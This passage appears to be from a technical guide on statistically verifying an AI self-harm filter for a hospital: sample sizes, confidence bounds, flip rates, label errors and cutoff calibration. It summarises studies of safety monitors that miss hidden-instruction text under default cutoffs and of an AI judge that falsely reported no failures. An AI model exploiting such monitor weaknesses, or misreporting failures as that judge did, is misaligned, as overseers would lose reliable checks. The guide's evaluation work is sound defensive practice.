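| 30 (FDA, Covid-19 tests) | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

Westgard and colleagues give slightly lower limits, 72% for 10 samples and 89% for 30, because they use a two-sided interval and an approximate formula.

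A single error makes the true detection rate much less certain. In COLA's example, the test detects nine of the 10 positives and clears all 10 negatives, so its total accuracy is 95%. That result would meet APHL's pass mark, but the true detection rate could be as low as 61%.

Allowing no misses doesn't solve the problem. If the hospital tests 20 self-harm messages and rejects any filter that misses one, it has about a 64% chance of rejecting a filter that truly detects 95% of such messages. If a filter passes, the hospital knows only that the filter probably detects at least 86% of them.

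The laboratory numbers were not intended for the hospital's situation. The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), which writes the main technical standards for laboratories, describes its guide to yes-or-no tests as a minimum for laboratories that verify a test. It warns that the study the guide describes is not for developers who need to establish a test's performance. The hospital is closer to the developer's position because no regulator has reviewed the filter vendor's evidence. APHL also advises laboratories to consider the harm a wrong result could do to a patient when they choose a sample size.

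Pathology laboratories don't always test the recommended number of cases either. The College of American Pathologists asks for at least 60 when a laboratory starts reading slides on a screen. *Relevance of the College of American Pathologists guideline* found that 68% of the studies it reviewed used fewer, and one used five.

### How to calculate a confidence bound

The lower bound on a detection rate is the rate at which a result as good as the one observed, or better, would happen only 5% of the time. If a filter's true detection rate is p, it catches all of n messages with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the lower bound after a perfect score:

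lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 messages, this is 0.05^(1/20) = 0.861, or about 86%.

If the filter misses k of the n messages, the hospital has to find the value of p at which the chance of k or fewer misses is 5%:

Σ C(n, i) × (1 − p)ⁱ × pⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i messages from n. The solution is the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound, which you can calculate in a spreadsheet with BETA.INV(0.05, n − k, k + 1). For k false alarms among n harmless messages, BETA.INV(0.95, k + 1, n − k) gives the upper bound on the false-alarm rate.

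Suppose the hospital tests the filter on 100 self-harm messages and it catches 95, the rate the vendor promised. The lower bound is 89.8%, so the test hasn't shown that the filter detects even 90% of such messages.

When a test of n messages produces no errors, the rule of three is a close enough approximation for most purposes. It puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 20 messages without a miss, the rule gives an upper bound of 15%, while the exact figure is 13.9%. For 300 messages, both are about 1%.

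### Testing a claimed rate against a minimum

To choose a sample size, the hospital needs two rates: the lowest it would accept (p₀) and the one it expects (p₁), for which it can use the vendor's claim. It also has to choose two risks. The usual choices are a 5% chance of passing a filter that only just fails to meet the minimum, and an 80% chance of passing one that performs as claimed. Statisticians call the second figure the test's power. The number of items is then approximately:

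n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 95% confidence and 80% power.

Suppose the hospital will accept no less than 90% detection and no more than 2% false alarms:

- For detection, p₀ = 0.90 and p₁ = 0.95. The formula gives [(1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.218) / 0.05]², or about 183 self-harm messages.
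- For false alarms, p₀ = 0.02 and p₁ = 0.01. The sign of the difference disappears when it is squared, and the formula gives 986, or about 990 harmless messages.

Exact binomial calculations give slightly smaller numbers. The hospital needs 179 self-harm messages, of which the filter may miss at most 11, and 969 harmless messages, of which it may flag at most 12. The power, which is the chance that a filter that meets its claim passes the test, rises and falls as the sample grows because the number of permitted errors must be a whole number. With 183 self-harm messages, the limit is still 11 misses, so the power is 79%, compared with 81% for 179 messages.

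The required number depends mostly on the gap between the two rates. If the hospital raised its minimum from 90% to 93%, it would need about 910 self-harm messages. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) reports similar calculations for a classifier that sorts patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, a Rwandan language, by urgency. Showing that the classifier recognizes more than 91% of critical cases would require 145 such cases if its true rate is 97%, 365 if it is 95% and 1,535 if it is 93%. These numbers are larger than the formula above would give because Bayizere uses a stricter, two-sided confidence level and requires the power to hold at slightly larger sample sizes too.

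If a vendor overstates its filter's detection rate, a hospital that relies on that rate to choose the number of test cases will choose too few. A filter that truly detects 93% meets the hospital's 90% minimum, but it will probably fail a test planned around 95%. The hospital could protect itself by planning for a rate a little below the claim.

### Finding enough harmful messages

If 0.5% of messages are about self-harm, nurses would have to read about 36,600 random messages to find 183 that are, which would take about 203 hours at 20 seconds each.

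Medical researchers face the same difficulty. In *Minimally acceptable criteria and required sample size for an accuracy study*, Vardanega, Bobrowska and colleagues (2026) planned a study of a blood test for sickle cell disease in a fetus. The test had to detect at least 96% of affected pregnancies. If its true rate was 96.5%, the study would need 12,448 affected pregnancies. Because 3.94% of the women eligible for the test carry an affected fetus, the study would have to enrol 315,824 women, which is more than 50 years' worth of eligible women in England. If the true rate was 99%, it would need 225 affected pregnancies and 5,709 women. The calculation uses 90% power and a somewhat stricter confidence level than the hospital's.

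The hospital can read far fewer messages if it first searches for likely self-harm messages. In the earlier example, 81 of the second model's 1,000 candidates were self-harm messages, so at that rate the hospital could collect 183 by reading about 2,300 candidates. But the confidence bound would then apply only to messages that the second model can recognize. To cover the rest, the hospital also needs a weighted random sample of the other messages. The simple binomial formulas don't work for weighted samples, so the hospital would need a statistician or suitable software to calculate the bound.

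Finding enough test cases can be difficult even with a targeted search. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) tested AI tools that look for flaws in records of other AI systems' work. The researchers wanted about 100 confirmed flaws to estimate the tools' detection rates. They had difficulty reaching that number, even though they deliberately reviewed more of the records that the tools had flagged. One tool's estimated detection rate was 74%, with an interval from 42% to 100%.

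Finding no misses in a sample of unflagged messages doesn't prove that the filter's detection rate is high. Suppose the hospital's nurses read a random 3,000 of a week's 19,706 unflagged messages and find none about self-harm. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of unflagged messages could still be about self-harm, which is about 20 misses a week. With 95 correct flags and 20 misses, the detection rate would be only 83%.

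To bring the limit down to ten misses a week, nurses would have to read about 5,900 unflagged messages and find none about self-harm. A filter that misses only five a week would pass that test 22% of the time, because the nurses would usually find at least one of the five.

These limits also assume that nurses recognize every self-harm message they read. Mohl and colleagues allow for missed cases by, in effect, dividing the rule of three's answer by the share of flaws that reviewers recognize. Ruling out a flaw rate of 5% after finding no flaws then takes about 75 records if reviewers recognize 80% of flaws and about 120 if they recognize half. If the hospital's nurses recognize 80% of self-harm messages, its limit of 20 misses a week rises to 25.

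### What a clean result proves

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to tests in which researchers send harmful prompts to an AI model and count the harmful replies. Companies often report that such a test found none. Kaur calculates how often a model with a given harm rate would produce a clean result by luck:

| Prompts in the test | True harm rate 1% | True harm rate 0.1% | True harm rate 0.01% |
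|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% |
| 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| 2,100 | 0.0% | 12.2% | 81.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.8% |

To keep the chance of finding no harmful replies below 5%, a test needs 299 prompts if the true harm rate is 1% and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so finding no harmful replies on it is good evidence against a harm rate of 1% but very weak evidence against 0.1%. Kaur recommends reporting the upper bound on the harm rate, which is 0.57% here at 95% confidence, instead of saying that the test found no harmful replies.

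The 2,995 comes from the same calculation as the hospital's sample of 3,000 unflagged messages. In each case, a clean result rules out a rate of about 0.1% or higher. Whether that is good enough depends on message volume. At the hospital, 0.1% is 20 messages a week.

The same formula limits claims about false alarms. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) uses the scores of normal items to set the cutoff for cameras that look for faulty products. Its method needs at least 299 normal items to support a false-alarm rate of 1% with 95% confidence. With 150, it can support a rate of about 2% at best.

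Kaur also calculates how much a test with no harmful replies should shift the odds that a model is only half as harmful as an unsafe one, rather than unsafe. If the unsafe model gives harmful replies to 1% of prompts, shifting the odds tenfold towards the safer model takes 458 prompts with no harmful replies. Someone who starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay would need 915 to justify release. Both figures assume the safer model is half as harmful. If it never gave harmful replies, about 230 prompts would shift the odds tenfold.

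Under this approach, a single error is also a poor reason to fail a product. A model with a 1% harm rate would give about five harmful replies to 520 prompts, and one with a 0.5% rate would give two or three. Exactly one harmful reply is nearly seven times as likely from the safer model, so that result is evidence for the lower rate. Similarly, a filter that misses only one of the hospital's 179 self-harm messages has done much better than the vendor claims, because the claimed rate implies about nine misses.

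These calculations apply only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur points out that a clean result sets no upper limit on the harm rate in service unless there is reason to think the test resembles real use. In a comparison of wording, the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench were more than three times as similar to one another as to a sample of 9,089 real user queries. That sample represents ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the two collections resemble real attacks.

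### Three ways to set the pass mark

The laboratory regulation requires performance comparable to the manufacturer's. If the hospital applies this by requiring a measured detection rate of at least the vendor's 95%, a filter that truly detects 95% will fail about half the time, however large the test.

The hospital could instead pass the filter unless the result clearly contradicts the claim. This rule favours the vendor when the test is small. A filter that truly detects 95% has about a 7.5% chance of missing three or more of 20 messages, so three misses wouldn't contradict the claim at the usual 5% level. A filter that detects only 80% would then pass about 41% of the time. The hospital can use this rule to decide whether to dispute the vendor's claim, but a pass doesn't show that the filter is good enough to use.

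**Minimum rates based on the consequences of errors.** *Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) recommends basing a test's minimum rates on what happens to patients after a wrong result. Researchers first decide how many missed cases and false alarms they could accept, then convert these numbers into minimum rates. Vardanega and colleagues did this in workshops with screening officials and other experts. A limit of nine missed cases a year led to a minimum detection rate of 96%, and a limit of two led to 99%.

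Suppose the hospital's clinicians decide they could accept at most ten missed self-harm messages a week, because other safeguards would catch some of those patients. With 100 such messages a week, the minimum detection rate is 90%. The nurses say they can handle the flags as long as at least one in six is real. If the filter produces 90 correct flags, it may raise at most 450 false alarms, or 2.3% of the 19,900 harmless messages. The hospital rounds this down to 2%. A filter that just met both limits would produce about 488 flags a week, which would take about 24 hours of nursing time at three minutes each.

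Setting the acceptable number of misses is the hardest part, and clinicians may disagree about it. Korevaar and colleagues describe a survey in which 67 of 84 paediatricians would accept missing no more than 5% of streptococcal throat infections, so the other 17 would presumably have accepted more. A hospital can survey its own staff and should probably ask patients too.

The pass mark for a filter can be that it does no worse than the present safeguard. Korevaar and colleagues say that a new medical test that replaces an old one should usually be at least as good on both error rates. In their example, doctors commonly accept a method for ruling out blood clots in the lung without a scan if no more than 3% of the patients it clears have a clot within three months, because that matches the failure rate after a negative result from an older X-ray method.

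For the hospital, the right comparison depends on what the filter replaces. If nurses now read every message and would stop doing so, the filter should be compared with the nurses. If they recognize 97% of self-harm messages, replacing them with a filter that detects 95% would mean more missed messages. But if nurses will still read everything within a day and the filter only moves urgent messages to the front, a message the filter misses waits no longer than it does now.

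Outperforming a weak safeguard doesn't show that a new filter is safe. Suppose the hospital currently relies on a keyword search that detects 70% of self-harm messages. Testing the new filter on only 14 such messages, with at most one miss, could show that it detects more than 70%. The hospital would also have to measure the keyword search, preferably on the same messages, and the uncertainty in both results would increase the number of messages it needs.

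The cost of errors is the best basis for the pass mark, because it relates directly to what happens to patients. The present safeguard can raise that minimum but shouldn't lower it. The vendor's claim is still useful for planning the test and for deciding whether to complain afterwards. With 179 self-harm messages, the possible results are:

| Misses | Is detection above 90%? | Is the 95% claim plausible? |
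|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | Shown | Yes |
| 12–14 | Not shown | Yes |
| 15 or more | Not shown | No |

A filter with the middle row's result may still be adequate. Korevaar and colleagues note that a test may miss its target only because the study was too small. The hospital could test more messages, but it should set the rules for this in advance, because repeated testing gives an inadequate filter more chances to pass. A filter that detects only 90% has nearly a 5% chance of passing one test, and nearly a 10% chance of passing at least one of two.

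The plan should also state how to count messages on which the filter gives no clear verdict. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns against discarding unclear results and suggests calculating the rates twice, once counting them all as positive and once as negative. For the pass mark, the hospital should count each unclear result according to what its software does with the message. For example, a self-harm message that reaches the assistant because the filter timed out counts as a miss.

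Clear pass marks are uncommon even in medicine. Korevaar and colleagues cite a review of 126 studies of diagnostic tests in which no more than 11% justified their sample size.

### Both error rates and several kinds of harm

A filter should pass only if it meets both minimums, since a filter can reach a high detection rate by flagging nearly everything. *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort* describes this as the standard rule for diagnostic tests. Requiring both makes the test harder to pass. If a filter that meets the vendor's claims has an 80% chance of passing on detection and the same chance on false alarms, it has only a 64% chance of passing both.

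To restore the overall chance of passing to 80%, each part of the test needs about 89% power. That takes about 235 self-harm messages and 1,260 harmless ones. Because harmless messages are much easier to collect, the hospital could instead test 2,000 of them and keep the number of self-harm messages at 179. The filter would then pass the false-alarm part about 98% of the time, and its overall chance of passing would be close to 80%.

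Vardanega and colleagues also raise the confidence level for each rate from 95% to about 97.5%. A rule that requires both rates to pass doesn't need this adjustment, because at 95% a filter with an unacceptable rate has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that rate.

If the hospital also wants to detect threats of violence, domestic abuse and drug misuse, it needs a separate sample for each, because a combined score can hide a serious weakness in one category. A filter that detects 98% of messages in three categories and 70% in the fourth averages 91%, which would pass a 90% minimum.

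Testing each category separately creates two further problems. If all four categories must pass and each test has 80% power, a filter that meets its claims will pass all four only 41% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 285 messages per category. If the hospital instead switches on whichever categories pass, it could have up to a 19% chance of accepting at least one inadequate category. A 98.75% confidence level for each category would keep that risk at 5% or below, but would require more messages. A hospital that can't find enough examples of a rare category should say that it has not verified the filter for that category.

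### Variants of the same message

The sample-size formulas assume that each message provides separate evidence. Ten rewrites of one message count for less than ten unrelated messages, because a filter that misses the original will probably miss many of the rewrites.

Bayizere found an extreme case in the evaluation set for the Kinyarwanda classifier. Software had generated all 17,942 rows from nine sentences by adding greetings, times and closing lines. Bayizere's pass-or-fail check counts distinct sentences, so it returned neither a pass nor a fail.

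Kaur describes the usual way to estimate how much evidence is lost. If each original has m variants and the correlation between their results is ρ, the effective sample size is:

n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Suppose nurses write 20 self-harm messages and a language model makes ten versions of each, for 200 in total. If the correlation between results for versions of the same message is 0.1, the 200 messages are equivalent to about 105 independent ones. If it is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 36. Kaur cautions that this is an approximation and that the hospital shouldn't put the effective number into the exact binomial formula. A statistical model that accounts for the grouping, such as a beta-binomial model, gives a proper bound.

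A simpler solution is to randomly pick one version of each original and count only that version. The hospital can still test the other versions to find weaknesses. It should also use only one message from each patient where possible, since the FDA's formulas assume one sample per patient.

If a red-teamer tries 100 wordings and uses each result to choose the next, Kaur counts the whole series as one trial. A second trial would require another person to start without knowing what the first had learned.

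### Correcting for wrong labels

Mistakes in the reference labels can make a good filter fail the test. Suppose experts have labelled 200 messages as self-harm, but ten of them are actually harmless. A filter that detects 95% of real cases and has the claimed false-alarm rate would flag, on average, 180.5 of the 190 real cases and almost none of the ten harmless messages. Its measured detection rate would be about 90.3% instead of 95%, so it would almost certainly fail to show detection above 90%.

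False-alarm rates are even more sensitive to labelling errors. If 20 of 2,000 messages labelled harmless are really about self-harm, the filter will correctly flag about 19 of them. The test will count these as false alarms, and together with about 20 real ones, they raise the measured rate from 1% to 1.9%.

If the hospital knows how many labels are wrong, it can correct the detection rate. Let v be the share of self-harm labels that are right and f the filter's false-alarm rate:

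true detection rate = [measured rate − (1 − v) × f] / v

With v = 0.95 and f = 0.01, a measured rate of 90.3% becomes 95% after correction. But the correction depends heavily on v. If 3% of the labels are wrong instead of 5%, the corrected rate is 93%, and if 7% are wrong, it is 97%. With only about 200 self-harm messages, the hospital would do better to have experts check every label than to rely on the correction.

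The formula also assumes that the filter and the labellers make unrelated mistakes. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the measured rate is already too high, and this correction will raise it further.

A similar correction, the Rogan–Gladen formula, estimates how common something is when an imperfect test has counted it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for results that a language model has labelled:

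true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the labelling model's detection rate, and specificity is the share of harmless items it leaves unmarked. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is for a poor labelling model.

When real misses are rare, even a good labeller can give an unstable estimate of how many there are. Suppose a language model reads all 19,706 unflagged messages from one week and marks 24 as self-harm. If its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 99.9%, the formula estimates about five real misses. With the same sensitivity, the estimate rises to about 18 if specificity is 99.95%, and falls below zero, which is impossible, if specificity is 99.85%. The hospital would need to check many thousands of harmless messages to measure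 specificity that precisely. It would be easier for nurses to read the 24 marked messages and a random sample of the rest.

A result of no failures is even less informative when a model does the labelling. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that reported no failures in a batch of conversations but recognized only about a fifth of known failure patterns. The paper concludes that such a result can't set an upper limit on the true failure rate unless people have independently labelled some of the data.

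When the hospital rechecks the messages on which the filter and the label disagree, it must also recheck a random sample of those on which they agree. Rechecking only the disagreements saves time, but the FDA advises against using results revised in this way. Every label that changes turns an apparent error into a correct verdict, so the filter's score can only improve. Errors that the filter and the labeller share remain hidden. In the earlier example, such errors raised the apparent detection rate from 85% to 94%, and rechecking only the disagreements would leave it at 94%.

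### Sample sizes by claim

The figures below assume 95% one-sided confidence, 80% power, correct labels and independent messages. Each row covers a single claim. The last column shows how many messages staff would have to read if they sampled at random from the hospital's traffic. For the final row, they would sample only from unflagged messages.

| Claim to show | True rate assumed | Items needed, normal approximation | Items needed, exact, with errors allowed | Messages to read |
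|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection above 80% | 95% | 31 | 30, up to 2 misses | 6,200 |
| Detection above 85% | 95% | 59 | 59, up to 4 misses | 11,800 |
| Detection above 90% | 97% | 83 | 76, up to 3 misses | 16,600 |
| Detection above 90% | 95% | 183 | 179, up to 11 misses | 36,600 |
| Detection above 95% | 98% | 252 | 234, up to 6 misses | 50,400 |
| Detection above 99% | 99.93% | – | 299, no misses | 59,800 |
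| False alarms below 5% | 1% | 122 | 124, up to 2 false alarms | about 125 |
| False alarms below 2% | 1% | 986 | 969, up to 12 false alarms | about 990 |
| Under 0.1% of unflagged messages harmful | 0.007% | – | 2,995, none harmful | 2,995 |

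## Whether the filter repeats its verdicts and where to set the cutoff

The sample sizes above assume that each message gets one fixed verdict. Many filters sometimes give different verdicts on the same message, so a filter could pass the hospital group's test one day and fail it the next. Laboratories check for this problem with a precision study. They also check that the manufacturer's normal values suit their own patients. The nearest equivalent for a filter is to check that the vendor's cutoff suits local messages.

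### How laboratories test precision

For tests with numerical results, many laboratories follow a CLSI standard called EP15. CLSI's *User Verification of Precision Implementation Guide* gives an example in which the laboratory measures each of two samples five times a day for five days. The days needn't be consecutive, and different people should run the test if possible. The laboratory then uses the 25 results for each sample to calculate how much results vary within a single run (repeatability) and how much they vary when differences between days are included.

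The laboratory then compares these figures with the manufacturer's, allowing for chance. *What's New in CLSI EP15-A3* (Carey, 2015) explains that even if a test's true variation exactly matched the manufacturer's figure, the laboratory's measurement would be higher half the time. EP15 therefore raises the manufacturer's figure to a "verification limit", which depends on the size of the experiment. The claim fails only if the laboratory's result is above that limit.

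Costa and Attard (2025), in *The Verification Process of a POC Blood Gas Analyser*, followed this procedure at a hospital in Malta. For one calcium control, the manufacturer claimed variation of 0.3% within a run. The hospital measured 0.37%, which passed because the limit was 0.40%. For a carbon dioxide control, the manufacturer claimed 0.8%, but the hospital measured 1.5%, which failed because the limit was 1.1%. Another calcium result also failed. Costa and Attard still concluded that the analyser met the manufacturer's precision claims. A test plan should state in advance how many such failures are acceptable.

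Carey also advises laboratories to decide before they start how much variation they can tolerate. A test can match its manufacturer's figure and still be too variable for the laboratory's purpose.

### The zone around the cutoff

A yes-or-no test has no standard deviation, so CLSI's EP12 standard uses the share of positive results instead. Westgard and Westgard describe three concentrations of the substance being tested for. Repeated tests on the same sample are positive 5% of the time at C5, 50% at C50, and 95% at C95. Between C5 and C95, the result depends partly on chance.

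To check this zone, a laboratory prepares one sample at C50, one 20% below it and one 20% above it, and tests each 20 to 40 times over five days. Of 20 tests at C50, between 6 and 14 should be positive. If the zone is narrow enough, the lower sample should test negative nearly every time and the higher sample positive nearly every time.

*Bridging practice and precision* reports a real example, a test that measures the protein HER2 in breast cancer tissue. The researchers tested each of a series of dilutions 36 times and found a C5 of 0.221, a C50 of 0.269 and a C95 of 0.318 nanomoles per gram. The zone from C5 to C95 is therefore within about 18% of C50. The researchers recommend that several specialists review the case of any patient whose result falls in this zone, along with other test results.

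The repeats have to include samples near the cutoff. *Hemolysis detection for ethanol measurement in whole blood samples before centrifugation* points out that repeating only strongly positive and strongly negative samples measures variation far from the point where decisions change. Likewise, a filter that flags "I want to kill myself tonight" 25 times out of 25 may still give inconsistent verdicts on "I don't see much point any more".

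A filter's score takes the place of the concentration. The hospital can pick messages that score close to the cutoff, although it can't produce a chosen score by dilution.

### Why a filter changes its verdict on the same text

One cause of changed verdicts is deliberate randomness. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses among them. At temperature zero, it always takes the most probable word. At higher temperatures, a model that gives "unsafe" a probability of 60% will sometimes answer "safe". *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that lowering the temperature from 1 to zero reduced the share of verdicts that changed from 13.3% to 2.8% for one model and from 13.9% to 7.9% for another. Both models were doing general judging tasks, not safety filtering.

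The changes that remain at temperature zero probably come from the vendor's servers. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can affect the order of the calculations. Some models also send each request through only some of their components, and which components they use may depend on the other requests being processed. If the scores for "safe" and "unsafe" are nearly equal, a tiny difference can change the verdict. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) treats these mechanisms as likely explanations but does not test them.

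The vendor may also have updated the model between two submissions.

Small changes in the score matter only near the cutoff. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. When Jev received the same messages again, its severity score changed 75% of the time, but the resulting action changed only 1% of the time.

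### Measured flip rates

The flip rate is the chance that two submissions of the same item get different verdicts. Li and colleagues measured it on 200 requests, half harmful and half harmless, and on 200 emails, resubmitting each item twice. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had language models judge whether AI agents had acted safely. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) includes repeated safety verdicts on identical chatbot replies. Ayyagari and *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) studied models that choose the better of two answers, a task unrelated to safety.

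| Study | Task | Repeats | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Filtering harmful requests | 200 items, three times each | Jev 1.0%; five language models 4.8–8.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Detecting phishing emails | 200 items, three times each | Jev and Llama Guard 3 0%; five language models 1.5–5.2% |
| Weng and colleagues | Judging the safety of agents' actions | 200–500 items, three times each, temperature zero | 0.7–6.8% |
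| *0%, 45%, or 99%* | Judging the safety of chatbot replies | Two sets of 100 items, twice each | 3–7% |
| Ayyagari | Choosing the better answer | 50 items, ten times each, temperature zero | 6.4% |
| *To Jev or Not to Jev* | Choosing the better answer | 50 items, twice each | Four models 0%; one model 4% |

Only the first row covers systems tested in the job the hospital has in mind. Li and colleagues give the language models' range as 4.0% to 8.6%, but their detailed results for phishing go as low as 1.5%. In the first row, they counted any change among four actions, including a change from "review" to "block", so a hospital that sends both to a nurse would see fewer meaningful changes.

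The 6.4% comes from one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 80% of the items. On the other 20%, about 32% of pairs of verdicts disagreed, which gives 6.4% overall. A test set with more close calls would have given a higher figure for the same model. Ayyagari found rates from 0.13% to about 10% across four models and a larger set of comparisons, so a deployer can't assume that a typical rate applies to its own filter.

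Small classifiers that run on the deployer's own machines may give more consistent verdicts. Llama Guard 3, which Li and colleagues ran on their own hardware, never changed a verdict, but Jev, a hosted service, was nearly as consistent.

A filter that repeats its verdicts can still be wrong. Jev had the lowest flip rate on harmful requests but also raised the most false alarms, flagging 27% of harmless requests, compared with 9–17% for the language models. The harmless requests were chosen to resemble harmful ones, so its false-alarm rate on everyday messages would probably be lower.

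If a filter is a general model given instructions, the wording of those instructions can also change its verdicts. Weng and colleagues rewrote a safety policy without changing its meaning. When they moved the exceptions to the front, the share of verdicts that changed was up to 9.1 percentage points higher than when they resubmitted the same text. The hospital should therefore repeat its tests after any edit to the instructions.

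### A repeatability test for the hospital

The hospital can adapt EP15 by submitting 40 messages five times a day for five days, for a total of 1,000 submissions. It needs more than two samples because messages differ in many more ways than tubes of blood. All 40 come from the working portion of its test set:

- 20 messages that score within 0.10 of the cutoff, half above it and half below;
- 10 clear self-harm messages that score well above the cutoff;
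- 10 clearly harmless messages that score well below it.

Staff should send exactly the same text each time and spread the submissions over quiet and busy hours. They should also ask the vendor to turn off caching, in which the system stores a verdict and returns it when the same text arrives again. Caching would make the filter look more consistent than it is.

Each message gets 25 verdicts, which form 300 possible pairs. If the filter flags a message k times, its flip rate is:

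k × (25 − k) / 300

Suppose the results are as follows:

| Split of the 25 verdicts | Flip rate | Near-cutoff messages | Clear messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 0 | 0% | 11 | 19 |
| 24 to 1 | 8% | 3 | 1 |
| 20 to 5 | 33% | 4 | 0 |
| 13 to 12 | 52% | 2 | 0 |
| **Average flip rate** | | **13.1%** | **0.4%** |

The average flip rate over all 40 messages is 6.7%, but this overstates the rate in normal use because the hospital deliberately chose so many messages that score near the cutoff. If 10% of its self-harm messages in normal use score within 0.10 of the cutoff, their overall flip rate is about 0.10 × 13.1% + 0.90 × 0.4%, or 1.7%.

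The invented vendor publishes no flip rate, so the hospital has to set its own pass marks. Two would be reasonable:

1. **Clear messages:** at most one of the 500 verdicts may differ from the usual verdict for that message. A filter that gives a stray verdict 1% of the time would pass only about 4% of the time, while one that does so 0.1% of the time would pass about 91% of the time. On clearly harmless messages, a stray rate of 1% would by itself cause nearly 200 false alarms a week, as many as the vendor claims in total.
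2. **Self-harm messages in normal use:** the weighted flip rate may be at most 2%. At that rate, if the hospital ran its 179-message detection test twice, about four messages would get a different verdict the second time. Some would change in each direction, so the number of misses would typically shift by about two. At 8%, about 14 verdicts would change and the number of misses would typically shift by about four, which is a lot when the limit is 11.

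The filter in the example passes both, but the 13.1% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 20 near-cutoff messages. The true average for such messages could be about 20%, which would make the weighted rate 2.4%. Like EP15, the second pass mark gives the vendor the benefit of the doubt, which is acceptable here because the detection test has its own minimum. If the result is close to 2%, the hospital should test more near-cutoff messages, since repeating the same 20 more often would do little to improve the estimate.

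Staff should also check whether verdicts on the same message disagree more often across days than within a day. Suppose the filter flags a message every time on the first three days and never on the last two. No pairs of verdicts from the same day disagree, but 60% of the pairs from different days do. That pattern suggests the vendor changed something on the fourth day.

If the filter gives no scores, the hospital can't tell in advance which messages are near the cutoff. It can instead submit every self-harm message in the working portion several times to measure the flip rate directly.

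A filter that fails may still be usable. The hospital can lower the temperature if the vendor allows it, or submit each message three times and take the majority verdict. If a filter flags a message 90% of the time, a majority of three would flag it about 97% of the time. Voting doesn't help with a message that the filter flags half the time, so a better solution is to send every message in the uncertain zone to a nurse, much as the HER2 researchers recommend for uncertain results.

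### Checking the vendor's cutoff against local messages

A laboratory can check a manufacturer's range of normal values with a small sample. In *Performance Verification of High Sensitivity Analyzer for TAT, PIC, TM, and t-PAIC*, a study of a blood-clotting analyser, researchers tested 20 healthy people and accepted the manufacturer's range if no more than two were outside it. Otherwise, they tested another 20, and if the second group also failed, the laboratory would set its own range.

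Twenty harmless messages would be far too few to check a filter's false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 5%, five times the vendor's claim, a test of 20 messages would still produce no false alarms about 36% of the time. The hospital needs the roughly 1,000 messages calculated earlier.

A default cutoff can fail badly on unfamiliar text. Li and colleagues tested two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on text with hidden instructions. The classifiers gave half of these texts scores of 0.002 or less, so a cutoff of 0.5 would have missed that half. The researchers then reset each cutoff using the scores of clean text, and the larger version caught 64% of the texts with hidden instructions. They aimed for a false-alarm rate of 1% but got 4–5%, because many clean texts had exactly the same score.

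A cutoff that causes few false alarms on one set of harmless text may cause many on another. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail for AI agents with a cutoff that had produced no false alarms on 192 harmless replies. On new kinds of legitimate task, the same cutoff gave false-alarm rates of 7.8% for one agent model and 35.9% for another. Similarly, a cutoff that the vendor chose using everyday chat could cause false alarms on a hospital's messages about wounds and double doses.

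The right cutoff may differ among hospitals in the same group. *Gate AI* (2026), a security benchmark, applies one cutoff to all its data sources. It then calculates the cutoff each source would need for a 1% false-alarm rate and reports how widely those cutoffs vary. The hospital group could make the same comparison across its hospitals.

### What the scores mean

A filter's scores are calibrated if they match how often messages with those scores are harmful. For example, 80% of messages that score 0.8 should be harmful. Researchers often summarize calibration with the expected calibration error, the average gap between a system's confidence and its accuracy.

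Good calibration is different from good detection. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard was among the best classifiers it tested but that its confidence was less reliable than that of some others. Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a filter's scores are perfectly calibrated on a vendor's test set that is half harmful. If each kind of message otherwise looks the same at the hospital, where 0.5% of messages are about self-harm, the scores mean something very different:

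| Score | Share truly harmful in the vendor's set | Share truly harmful at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 33% |

The calculation converts each score to odds and multiplies them by the hospital's odds of a harmful message, 0.005/0.995. A cutoff of 0.50 therefore doesn't mean that a flagged message is more likely than not to be about self-harm. The hospital should adjust the cutoff by experiment.

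Some filters leave little room to adjust the cutoff. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a filter that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The filter scored 99.8% of items at zero or one, and when the researchers limited false alarms to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its detection rate. The hospital should check how a filter's scores are spread before buying it for its adjustable cutoff.

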